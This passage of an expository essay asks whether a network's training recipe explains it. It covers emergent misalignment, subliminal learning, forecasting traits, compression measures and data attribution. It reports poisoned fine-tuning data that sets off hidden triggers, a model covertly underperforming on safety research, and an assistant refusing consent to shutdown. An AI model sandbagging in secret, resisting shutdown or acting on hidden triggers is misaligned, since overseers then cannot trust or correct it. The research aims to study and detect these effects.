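The fine-tuned models still gave many normal answers, and models trained on the same data differed in how often they misbehaved. *Position* (2026) describes a common way to measure the rate. Researchers collect many answers to eight open questions, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. The paper applied this method to models fine-tuned on odd but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic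 preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned, and after training on scatological preferences, 47 of 1,039 were (4.5 per cent). Another team had reported 4.0 per cent after training on deliberately misaligned code. The experiments weren't run side by side, so the small differences between these rates mean little. However, someone screening the data for malicious content would have had no reason to reject either set of preferences.

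Evans's team got another unexpected result from harmless data. They fine-tuned a model on about 200 examples in which a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives one that was common in the 19th century but has since fallen out of use. The model began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. It named the electric telegraph as a recent invention and expressed 19th-century views about men and women. This happens with only some language models, and the team is still trying to find out why.

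Knowing the data can be an advantage, though. In another experiment, the team trained a model on recipes, most of them harmless. Only the recipes with fish or seafood contained a poisonous ingredient. When asked how to make money quickly, the model suggested freelancing, but when asked how to do so in the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Someone who had read the recipes would know to ask about the sea, which an outside tester might never think to do.

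### Knowing only the last stage

Someone who thinks that knowing a network's training amounts to understanding it can object that Betley and colleagues knew only the last part of GPT-4o's training, their own few thousand lines of fine-tuning data. Only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model before that, and the surprising behaviour depended on what the model had learned then.

That is a fair objection to the experiment, but developers who know the earlier training have had similar surprises. Anthropic trained some of its own models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to test their capabilities. According to Evans, these models had some malicious tendencies that Anthropic hadn't intended and at first didn't notice. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing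 it, and that the company hadn't found the exact cause.

### Explanations after the event

In Evans's explanation, a language model first learns to imitate all kinds of writers and only later learns to play a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on insecure code then has to change the assistant's character to fit the new examples. A generally malicious character would fit, and so would one that is helpful and honest about everything except Python code. Malicious characters are common in the text the model learned from, while the other kind hardly exists there, so training tends to produce a malicious one.

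*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) provides some support for this. A network can learn the narrow behaviour alone if training includes an extra penalty, but the general version reached a lower loss and was harder to disturb, which would explain why ordinary gradient descent arrives at it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports the effect in reinforcement learning too. It also identifies patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to misaligned characters and could be used to steer the behaviour. The written reasoning of some of OpenAI's models included mentions of adopting a "bad boy persona".

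Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on a generally evil character. Rewriting the same bad advice as computer code roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. They also tested whether models trained on different data share one internal direction of misalignment. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. If both models had acquired the same evil character, removing either direction should have lowered the rate.

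Some reported features of the effect may also come from accidents in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes an initial finding that a few good examples were enough to undo the misalignment almost at once. Most of this quick recovery turned out to depend on the length of the answers in the two datasets. Once the lengths were evened out, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Researchers agree about what happened and have the data, the procedure and more than a year of experiments, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) concludes that the reason such narrow data have such broad effects "remains contested".

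### A preference hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader can at least find something in the data related to the result, such as the deceived user. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues, including Evans, described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a hidden instruction to love owls and had it continue thousands of sequences of numbers. They filtered its answers to remove anything that might refer to owls, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on what was left. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often said "owl" (about 60 per cent of the time, according to Evans's interviewer).

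The effect worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, that is, from the same trained weights. It failed when, for example, one was a GPT model and the other was Meta's Llama. Evans argues that the numbers therefore can't contain an obscure cultural reference to owls, since Llama had learned from much the same text and should have picked it up. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that merely shuffling the numbers within the answers destroys the effect. The rule about base models has exceptions. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that a trait can pass between different models if the teacher is asked about a broad range of subjects, but such data may contain ordinary clues to the trait.

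A tiny example shows how meaningless data can transfer a skill between networks. Suppose a teacher and a student network each have one trainable weight w, which starts at 1, and turn an input x into a main output wx and a spare output 2wx. Training the teacher's main output to turn 2 into 6 raises its w to 3. This also changes its spare output, which nobody trained, from 2x to 6x. The student is then trained only to copy the teacher's spare output, on a single example with input 5 and target 30. This raises its w to 3 as well, so its main output now triples any number, although its training included no example of tripling.

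Suppose another student's spare output is 4wx. The same example moves its w to 1.5, so its main output is half the teacher's. Someone who sees only "input 5, output 30" can't tell which result training will produce without knowing the starting network.

### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result for networks with any number of weights. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights θ₀, and the teacher takes one small step of gradient descent on some task, changing its weights by Δ_T. For any input, the teacher's outputs that the student will copy change by about JΔ_T, where J is the table of slopes of those outputs with respect to each weight.

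The student hasn't moved yet, so JΔ_T is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If it takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared gap, with step size η, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T. (Jᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped, and it converts a correction to the outputs into a correction to the weights.) To check whether the two steps point in similar directions, we multiply the two changes for each weight and add up the products:

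Δ_T · Δ_S = η |JΔ_T|².

A square can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. The teacher moved in the direction that reduces its own loss fastest, so a small step by the student makes it better at the teacher's task, or at worst no worse, whatever inputs it was given. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights than the teacher, because most of the gap between their outputs then comes from the different starting points, and closing it need not move the student in the direction the teacher took.

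The theorem covers a single step. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. It also gives only the sign of the effect, and |JΔ_T|² could be too small to notice.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, looked at what happens over a whole training run. Their network had about 270,000 weights, one output for each of the ten digits, and three spare outputs. The teacher learned to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, with no training on the spare outputs. The student started from the same initial weights and learned to copy the teacher's spare outputs on 60,000 pictures of random noise. It never saw a digit or a label. Over 100 seeds, the students classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, compared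 with about 10 per cent for guessing.

At 78 per cent of the steps, the student's gradient pointed at least slightly in the direction that would improve digit recognition. The agreement was tiny, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, but digit recognition depended on it. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, though the students still copied the spare outputs as well as before.

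The student's complete specification consists of its starting weights, pictures of noise, three target numbers for each picture, and a standard training procedure. A person could carry out every step correctly on paper and never suspect that the finished network can recognise handwritten digits. The data alone cannot explain this ability, because a student with different starting weights learns little or nothing about digits from the same pictures and targets.

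Theory can predict the effects of some changes to this small case. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a quantity related to the neural tangent kernel to measure how much the main output for a digit moves when training corrects a spare output for a noise picture. The paper derives that fewer spare outputs should transmit less of the skill, and that noise should work better than structured pictures because it activates more of the layers that the two kinds of output share. Its experiments agreed with both predictions and confirmed that the shared start was necessary.

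### Settings nobody would think to check

Experiments on language models give less clear-cut results. Most of them use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W₀ unchanged and trains an addition to it, W = W₀ + (α/r)BA. B and A are narrow tables, α scales the addition, and r, the rank, limits its complexity.

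Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect rises and then falls as the LoRA rank increases. A love of cats passed to the student best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't pass at all. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. One student was fine-tuned with the default prompt "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant". It mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt and in 13 per cent when given an empty one, not far above the original model's 9 per cent.

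Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the activations by a roughly constant amount. Adding that shift directly, as a steering vector, has much the same effect as giving the instruction. The researchers found that fine-tuning the student on the numbers the teacher generated shifts its activations in a similar way. Undoing this shift removed more than half, though not all, of the preference the student had acquired.

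They too saw no effect when they trained all the weights, and none with plain gradient descent. The effect appeared with Adam, a common method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Another team has reported the effect with plain gradient descent after tuning the settings, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result. Plain gradient descent on all the weights is the case closest to the theorem, so the theorem can't be the full explanation for language models. The theorem allows for an effect in that case, but not necessarily a detectable one.

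A training specification would include the rank, the system prompt and the optimiser. Yet before these experiments, someone reading it would have had no reason to think that the choice of rank could determine whether a model acquired a preference for eagles.

### Forecasts that succeed

Researchers have since learned to predict some of these effects. In 2025, Evans and others working with Anthropic introduced persona vectors. To find the vector for a trait such as flattery, they average a model's activations over answers that show the trait and subtract the average over answers that don't. Before fine-tuning, they can check how far each training example moves the activations along that vector, compared with the model's normal activity. Examples that move them a long way are likely to strengthen the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the vectors predicted the personality changes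 that fine-tuning produced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that the method flags harmful examples that text-based filters miss.

This forecast uses the data and measurements inside the model, which the recipe alone doesn't supply. Someone with only the recipe would first have to build the model that the fine-tuning starts from.

Other successful forecasts also use the starting model. Blank and colleagues added each of 16 animal vectors to an untrained student and recorded how often it named that animal. The animals it named more often were mostly the ones it later learned to prefer from the numbers, and it learned no preference for the four that the vectors couldn't make it name. Li and colleagues, the Chicago team that disputes the evil-character account, measured how far the activations for a new question lay from the average for the training data. The fine-tuned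 model gave more harmful answers to closer questions, and the rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data (−1 would be perfect). They averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 questions, so forecasts for a single question are probably worse. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used activations from before fine-tuning to account for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions in later scores.

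The Chicago team also found where its method fails. Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly changes its meaning, but could move the answer's harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. Distance from the training data didn't predict these swings. Another measure predicted them better, but the team had fitted it to answers from models that had already been fine-tuned, so it wasn't a forecast made before training.

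In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues come closest to testing what someone can learn by reading the training data. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would noticeably increase a given fault, such as deception. Leading language models read samples of the data and did little better than chance. Guessing would score 50 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 51.0. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did worse than chance.

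Chen and colleagues then split the problem into two steps. A language model first searches the dataset and rates how consistently it encourages the fault in question and how strongly it encourages misbehaviour of any kind. A simple formula then combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it. This raised the score to 69.7 per cent on new datasets and on models stronger than any used to fit the formula. The rating for misbehaviour of any kind contributed most to the predictions, which fits the finding that narrow data have broad effects. However, the test used multiple-choice questions, and when they used the ratings to clean real training data, it was unclear whether the resulting models behaved better in open conversation.

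### A limit of principle or a young science

Even in principle, the training data alone can't always show what a network will learn. The student with the spare output 2wx and the one with 4wx learned different things from the same example, so no theory could have predicted both results from the example alone. This argument doesn't apply to a complete training specification, which includes the starting weights or the means to produce them.

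It is harder to say whether the complete specification has a similar limit. The successes above don't settle the question, because a rough forecast can work even where only simulation gives the exact result. They do show that people failed to foresee emergent misalignment in 2025 partly because they didn't yet know what to measure. Subliminal learning was also a surprise, but researchers could have worked out its direction earlier with a few lines of algebra, at least for a single small step from a shared starting point.

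The forecasts so far work only for traits that somebody has named in advance, and better accuracy won't change that. A persona vector for flattery predicts flattery, and Chen and colleagues' questions cover 16 faults that other researchers had already described. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A team that had checked the list of old bird names for deception, flattery and malice would have found nothing wrong, because nobody had thought to test whether training on it would make a model respond as if it were the 19th century.

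## Whether the training recipe is a shorter description of the network

People would need a readable description of the whole network to look for faults that nobody has named in advance. The weights are far too numerous to read. The training recipe looks more promising because it describes in a few pages how every weight came about, and finding a shorter description is one test of understanding.

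### The case for the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argued that knowing the training recipe may be the best understanding anyone can currently have. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and students learn what those lines do in an ordinary course. The trained network, however, has millions of weights. Nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew felt able to say how it tells a cat from a dog, although anyone could inspect all its weights.

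The recipe is also more useful than the trained network alone. People who know the architecture, the loss and the learning rule can alter them to build networks for other tasks. Someone given a trained image classifier without the recipe could do little with it except classify the same kinds of images.

Lillicrap and Kording thought that the descriptions of some skills can't be shortened much. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short set of rules for judging a Go position at a glance. Writers of Go books have long tried to produce one, but however many rules they include, the ones they leave out would still improve a player's game considerably.

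Recognising objects may be more like Go, because much of what people know about the world consists of separate facts. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies all these facts, and people know roughly 30,000 kinds of object. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, attempts to shrink networks that classify ImageNet pictures had mostly stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and nobody could understand how the smaller networks worked either.

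Lillicrap and Kording divided a network into a short part that people can understand and a long part that comes from the world. They suspected that brains are similar, and advised neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They also doubted the comparison with a gas, because physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure only if its atoms are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique. Roberts and Yaida later used the same comparison to express their hopes for a theory of deep learning.

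This was a conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording conceded that a compact account of trained networks might still appear. Researchers can run any experiment on a network, and people have often managed things that once seemed impossible. They suggested that success would mean having a language in which programmers could write a good image classifier or Go player without training it. They also allowed that such an account might be impossible, or that only an AI more capable than people might understand it.

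Their argument doesn't account for the training data. They admitted that reading millions of pictures and labels aloud to someone wouldn't convey what the collection as a whole contains. So the recipe they could explain to students left out the data, and the network can't be produced without it.

### Counting the data

Kolmogorov complexity makes it possible to say how much this omission matters. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and stops:

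K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x },

where U is a fixed computer and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A million zeros have a low complexity, because "print 0 a million times" is enough. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a high one, because there is usually no shorter way to describe them than to list them. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it receives y as input, without counting the length of y.

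A program that trains OPEN-1B from scratch has to contain the 400 billion tokens of training text. The model's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so each token in the text takes 17 bits to specify, and the whole text takes 850 gigabytes (GB).

A good compressor can do much better by giving likely tokens shorter codes. A token with probability p needs about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability ½ needs one bit. Donaghy and colleagues report that OPEN-1B's final loss on text it hadn't seen was 2.58 nats per token, or 3.72 bits. At that rate, the training text shrinks to about 186 GB. But to decompress it, the receiver would need the finished model, which is what the recipe is supposed to produce.

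Prequential coding avoids this problem. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender compresses the first batch of text using the network's predictions, and the receiver decompresses it. Both then train on that batch, so they have the same slightly better network for the next one. By the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network. The two networks must stay identical to the last bit, so the method depends on the exact arithmetic that Gensyn worked to achieve. The total length of the compressed message is the loss added up over the whole run. For OPEN-1B, the losses that Donaghy and colleagues published for different stages of training imply about 194 GB.

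The finished model has 1.61 billion 16-bit weights, or 3.2 GB. The recipe, including its data, is therefore about 60 times as long as the network. With a compressor twice as good, the recipe would still be about 30 times as long.

The training text counts toward the length of the recipe, even though Gensyn took it from four public collections and the recipe could list a few web addresses instead. Those addresses are short only because somebody else stores the text. A link to the finished weights is just as short, but it isn't a compressed description of the network.

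The commenter who called networks "basically theory simulatable" specified that the person has the training data. The relevant quantity is then K(θ | D), the length of the shortest description of the weights θ given the data D. This is small, because the description needs only the code, the settings, the seed and the rules for rounding. The 100 lines that Lillicrap and Kording had in mind rely on large software libraries, which also count, but even 30 megabytes of software would be about 1 per cent of the size of OPEN-1B's weights.

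A small K(θ | D) means that everything in the network follows from the data and a short program. That is worth knowing because it rules out any other source. But K(θ | D) is small for every network with a known recipe, whether or not there is anything in the network to understand. If engineers trained a network to memorise a million labels chosen by coin toss, K(θ | D) would be just as small, although the labels would have no pattern.

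Some other short program might print OPEN-1B's weights. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that every formal system has a limit, and that the system can't prove any particular string's complexity exceeds it. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues put this limit at no more than a few thousand bits in typical cases. So nobody can prove that OPEN-1B's weights need anything like 3.2 GB. But nobody has a page of code that prints them, and the training recipe with its data is certainly longer than a page.

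### A training run that takes fewer bits than the weights

The training text makes OPEN-1B's recipe so long partly because it records the writers' exact words, and many of those word choices hardly affect what the network learns. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a network so that its description leaves out such details. The network being described, the student, generates its own training examples, and a second network, the teacher, chooses which of them the student trains on. The teacher usually learns from real text, but the description records only the teacher's choices.

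To see why this saves space, suppose that the teacher thinks the next word is equally likely to be "cat" or "dog", while the student gives "cat" a probability of ¼ and "dog" ¾. The teacher picks a word at random. With a code based on the student's probabilities, it takes 2 bits to send "cat" and 0.42 bits to send "dog", or 1.21 on average. But the student doesn't need that particular word. It only needs some word that follows the teacher's probabilities. The student can use a known seed to generate a list of candidates, and the message then says which candidate to accept. Apart from a small overhead, the average cost is

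KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ (Q(x)/P(x)),

where Q stands for the teacher's probabilities and P for the student's. In this example it comes to 0.21 bits, and if teacher and student agreed completely it would be zero.

For networks with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, Qiu and colleagues found that prequential coding took more space than listing every weight with 32 bits. The new method took less than 4 bits per weight. For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, it came close to 1 bit per weight, and the figure fell as the models grew. (OPEN-1B learned from about 250 tokens per weight, so these results don't show how far it could be compressed.)

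Larger networks also needed fewer bits than smaller ones to reach the same loss, even with about a hundred times as many weights. This weakens Lillicrap and Kording's contrast between 100 lines of code and millions of weights, because counting weights can greatly overstate how much a network has learned.

A training recipe can be shorter than the network it produces, even with its data included. But the method describes only the student network exactly. For a network already trained in the ordinary way, it describes an approximate copy. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the messages' lengths without writing them out, because finding the right candidates can take exponentially long.

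The messages would not help a reader either, because they are only the serial numbers of accepted candidates and cannot be interpreted without rerunning the student's training. At 1 bit per weight, the messages for a network with 100 million weights would still take up 12.5 megabytes.

### When the recipe really is short

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games or any other training data collected in advance. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a short program can carry out the training. Running that program with a given seed produces all the games the network learns from. As with other reinforcement learning, an exact replay might also need a record of the timing, but engineers could design a run that doesn't need one.

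The resulting chess network has tens of millions of weights, so in this case the recipe compresses the network very well. The recipe also passes Barnett's test. He objected that a person would need to memorise all the training data, but someone who learned the rules of chess and the training algorithm could start with a blank sheet of paper and eventually write down every weight.

AlphaZero also complicates the claim that Go can't be compressed. Its training recipe is a short description of a very strong player, and a perfect player has an even shorter description. A program can try every sequence of moves to the end of the game, then choose the move that guarantees the best result against any defence. This method, called minimax, works well for tic-tac-toe. But Lillicrap and Kording estimated that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games, so no computer will ever finish the calculation.

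Lillicrap and Kording allowed for this by saying that no one knows a compact way to value a Go position *instantaneously*. As far as anyone knows, playing Go well takes either a long description or a great deal of time. The same may be true of facts about balloons. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a fairly simple program might reproduce natural data by simulating the laws of physics, but it would need too much computing power for anyone ever to run it.

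Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so by this measure AlphaZero's network contains almost no information beyond the rules of chess and the training program. Yet chess players can learn things from the network about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions that they couldn't learn just by reading the rules.

### Charging for time

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program:

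Kt(x) = min { |p| + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x },

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. This might seem to be what the argument needs, since it gives a lower score to a description that people can use quickly. But the logarithm makes time extremely cheap. Training OPEN-1B took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which adds only 72 bits. The person with the pen would need more than a hundred trillion years to do those operations, and Kt counts them as nine characters of text.

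The logarithm of running time makes sense in Levin's definition because Kt measures how hard it is to find x by trying out programs. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so searching for a program one bit longer takes about as much extra work as letting every program run twice as long. But someone who wants to know what a network does has a fixed amount of time, and a description one bit shorter doesn't make up for another century of computation.

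Charles Bennett's logical depth, from 1988, counts the time itself. It is the smallest number of steps in which a program of nearly the shortest possible length can print x:

depth_c(x) = min { t(p) : U(p) = x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c },

where c sets how many extra bits the program may have. A million zeros are shallow, because the short program that prints them is also fast. A million coin tosses are shallow too, since the shortest program more or less lists them. A string is deep if it has a short description but every such description takes a long time to unfold.

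AlphaZero's weights may well be logically deep, since the only short program anyone knows for producing them has to play through all the training games, though nobody has proved that there isn't a faster one. OPEN-1B's weights could be shallow even though training them took a lot of computation. If nothing much shorter than the 3.2 GB file can produce them, then a program that just prints the file is nearly as short as possible, and it finishes quickly. Logical depth therefore doesn't measure how much work went into making something, or what people might learn if they don't have time to run the short program.

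### What someone with limited time can learn

Finzi and colleagues introduced *epiplexity*, short for epistemic complexity, to measure how much structure an observer with limited computing power can find in data. Suppose the observer may use only programs that finish within T steps. Each program P assigns a probability P(x) to every possible dataset x. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises

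|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using that program. For P*, the first term is the epiplexity S_T(X) and the second is the time-bounded entropy H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time have low epiplexity, because that probability is the only pattern in them. Their entropy is about 469,000 bits, which is roughly what it takes to record exactly where the tails fall. A novel has both structure and unpredictable details.

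What counts as structure depends on the observer's resources. Finzi and colleagues proved that the output of a secure pseudo-random generator looks almost entirely random, with practically no structure, to any observer with a realistic limit on computing time. Yet its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny, because a short program and a seed can produce it. A network's starting weights are similar. "Seed 42" describes them completely, but a reader would find no structure in the list of numbers.

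Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on rows of cells that are either on or off and change in steps, like a one-dimensional Game of Life. Each cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. They compared three:

- Under rule 15, a cell takes the opposite state to its left neighbour.
- Under rule 30, a cell copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both off. Otherwise, it takes the opposite state to its left neighbour.
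- Under rule 54, a cell switches if at least one neighbour is on, and otherwise stays as it is.

The researchers trained language models of various sizes to predict what a row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps. They measured epiplexity for a dataset of 100 million tokens. The models quickly learned rule 15, which only moves the pattern 48 places to the right. They made no progress on rule 30, so the data had high entropy but no measurable epiplexity. On rule 54 they kept improving with more computing power, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules fit in a sentence or two, so the length of the recipe doesn't indicate how much there is to learn from what it produces.

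Another experiment shows how the answer changes with the time available. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps. Some models had to predict the final row directly, while others first wrote out intermediate rows, advancing four steps at a time. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better. As the direct models received more computing power, their epiplexity rose, probably because they were learning about patterns that travel along the row and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. The advantage disappeared when the models advanced eight or more steps at a time.

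The second kind of model is like someone who replays a network's training. Both need very little information because they have time to follow a simple rule all the way to the result. Someone with less time needs more information. Nobody has enough time to replay the training of a network like OPEN-1B, so even people who know the short recipe still need the longer description.

The length of that description is harder to measure. A quick estimate of epiplexity is the total length of the prequential code minus the length of the same text encoded with the finished model. For OPEN-1B, this gives 194 − 186, or about 8 GB. That must overstate what the model learned, because its weights take up only 3.2 GB. Finzi and colleagues also found that this shortcut usually gives an estimate several times larger than the more careful teacher-student method. Even 3.2 GB is less than 2 per cent of the compressed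 training text, so most of the text's length comes from details that the model couldn't predict and didn't retain.

Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures only how much structure a model extracts, whatever that structure is about. A network that has learned chess openings could have the same score as one that has learned French verbs, and a harmful habit would raise the score just as a useful skill would.

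## Tracing behaviour back to the training data

Someone who discovers harmful behaviour in a network wants to know which training data caused it. A training specification is most useful here, because it lets them answer Woodward's what-if questions. They can remove one document, repeat the training run with the same seed and arithmetic, and attribute any difference between the two networks to that document.

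Few sciences can repeat an event with only one thing changed, as rerunning a network's training can. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo, and a historian can't rerun a war without one of the generals. Someone who has only a network's weights can't rerun its training either. The rerun needs the original random seed, because a new one can change enough of the network's answers to hide the effect of one example. It doesn't require anyone to understand the network first. Betley and colleagues had no theory of emergent misalignment when they retrained their model on altered data, but the results still helped them narrow down its cause.

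Answering each question this way takes another training run. Testing the effect of removing each of OPEN-1B's 332 million documents separately would take its 48 GPUs about 25 million years. Starting each run from the last saved state before the document appears would, on average, only halve that time. Documents can also affect the model's behaviour in combination, and the number of possible combinations has about 100 million digits.

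The owner also has to decide what removing a document means. Deleting one from OPEN-1B's training text would shift the contents of every later window, so it is cleaner to leave the document in place and multiply its loss by zero.

### Estimating the effect of one example

Data attribution is the attempt to predict the results of such reruns without doing them. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) brought an older statistical tool for this into deep learning. Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose training has found the weights θ that minimise it, so the slope ∇R(θ) is zero. Let f(θ) be the quantity we want to explain, such as the network's output for one input.

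Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the loss becomes R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At the old weights, this loss has a slope of ε∇L(z, θ), so they no longer minimise it. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, the slope of R changes by about HΔ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of the loss's curvatures. The new minimum is where the two slopes cancel:

HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ).

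To find the effect on f, we multiply each weight's movement by the slope of f for that weight and add up the products. Per unit of ε, this gives the influence function:

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Roughly, an example has a large influence if it pulls the weights in a direction that strongly affects f but raises the loss on the other examples only a little. Removing the example changes its weight in the training loss by −1/n, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/n.

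Suppose the one-weight network f(x) = wx has two training examples, one with input 2 and desired output 6, the other with input 1 and desired output 8. No value of w fits both, and the average squared error is lowest at w = 4. The output for input 10 is then 40, and we want to know how the second example affects it. The slope of that output with respect to w is 10, the curvature of the average loss is 5, and the slope of the second example's loss is 2 × (4 − 8) = −8. The second example's influence on the output is therefore −10 × (1/5) × (−8) = 16. Because it is one of two examples, removing it should change the output by −16/2 = −8, to 32. Retraining without it gives w = 3 and an output of 30.

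The estimate is slightly off because removing the example also changes the curvature, which the formula holds fixed. One example usually matters less in a larger dataset. With four copies of the first example instead of one, for instance, the formula predicts that w will end at 3.02, and the correct value is 3.

### Why the formula struggles with deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. A simple linear classifier for handwritten digits comes close to meeting these assumptions. Koh and Liang removed the 500 most influential examples one at a time, retrained the classifier after each removal, and found that the formula had predicted the changes well.

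Deep networks generally violate both assumptions. Engineers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The two-weight network f(x) = abx fits the first example whenever ab = 3, so its loss is lowest along a whole curve. The loss has zero curvature along that curve, so H has no inverse. Researchers get round this by adding a term to H, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula then no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining. For OPEN-1B, H would also have about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

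Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights. In one case, they looked for the training passages that most influenced an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but were about unrelated subjects, including Anglican bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passage came from a science fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, doesn't want its crew to leave.

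These results are suggestive, but Grosse and colleagues didn't check them by retraining. Instead, they checked their approximation against a related quantity for small changes around the finished weights only. They expected the method to miss larger events in training, such as the formation of circuits, and they could search only a fraction of the training text.

### Differentiating a whole training run

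Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the entire training run as one calculation. Its inputs are the weights given to the training examples, normally all 1, and its output is the quantity of interest. They calculate exactly how that output responds to a small change in each example's weight. This avoids assuming that training ends at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface.

The one-weight network with its original example, input 2 and desired output 6, shows how this works. If w starts at 1 and the step size is 0.1, the first step adds 1.6 to w and the second adds 0.32, which gives 2.92. Suppose training stops there. Each step changes w by an amount proportional to u, the weight given to the example. To estimate the effect of u on the final w, we work backwards. The second step contributes 0.32. The first contributes 1.6, but the second step shrinks any difference in w to a fifth,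 so only 0.32 of that remains. The total is 0.64. Lowering u from 1 to 0.9 should therefore lower w by 0.064, to 2.856. Redoing both steps with u at 0.9 gives 2.843. The older formula assumes that training has reached w = 3, where this example no longer changes w, so it would predict no change.

Working backwards requires the weights from every step in reverse order, and a large run produces too many to store. As *GUILD* (2026) explains, the algorithm saves a few checkpoints and reruns the training between them whenever it needs an intermediate state. It therefore depends on being able to replay the training, which a full specification makes possible.

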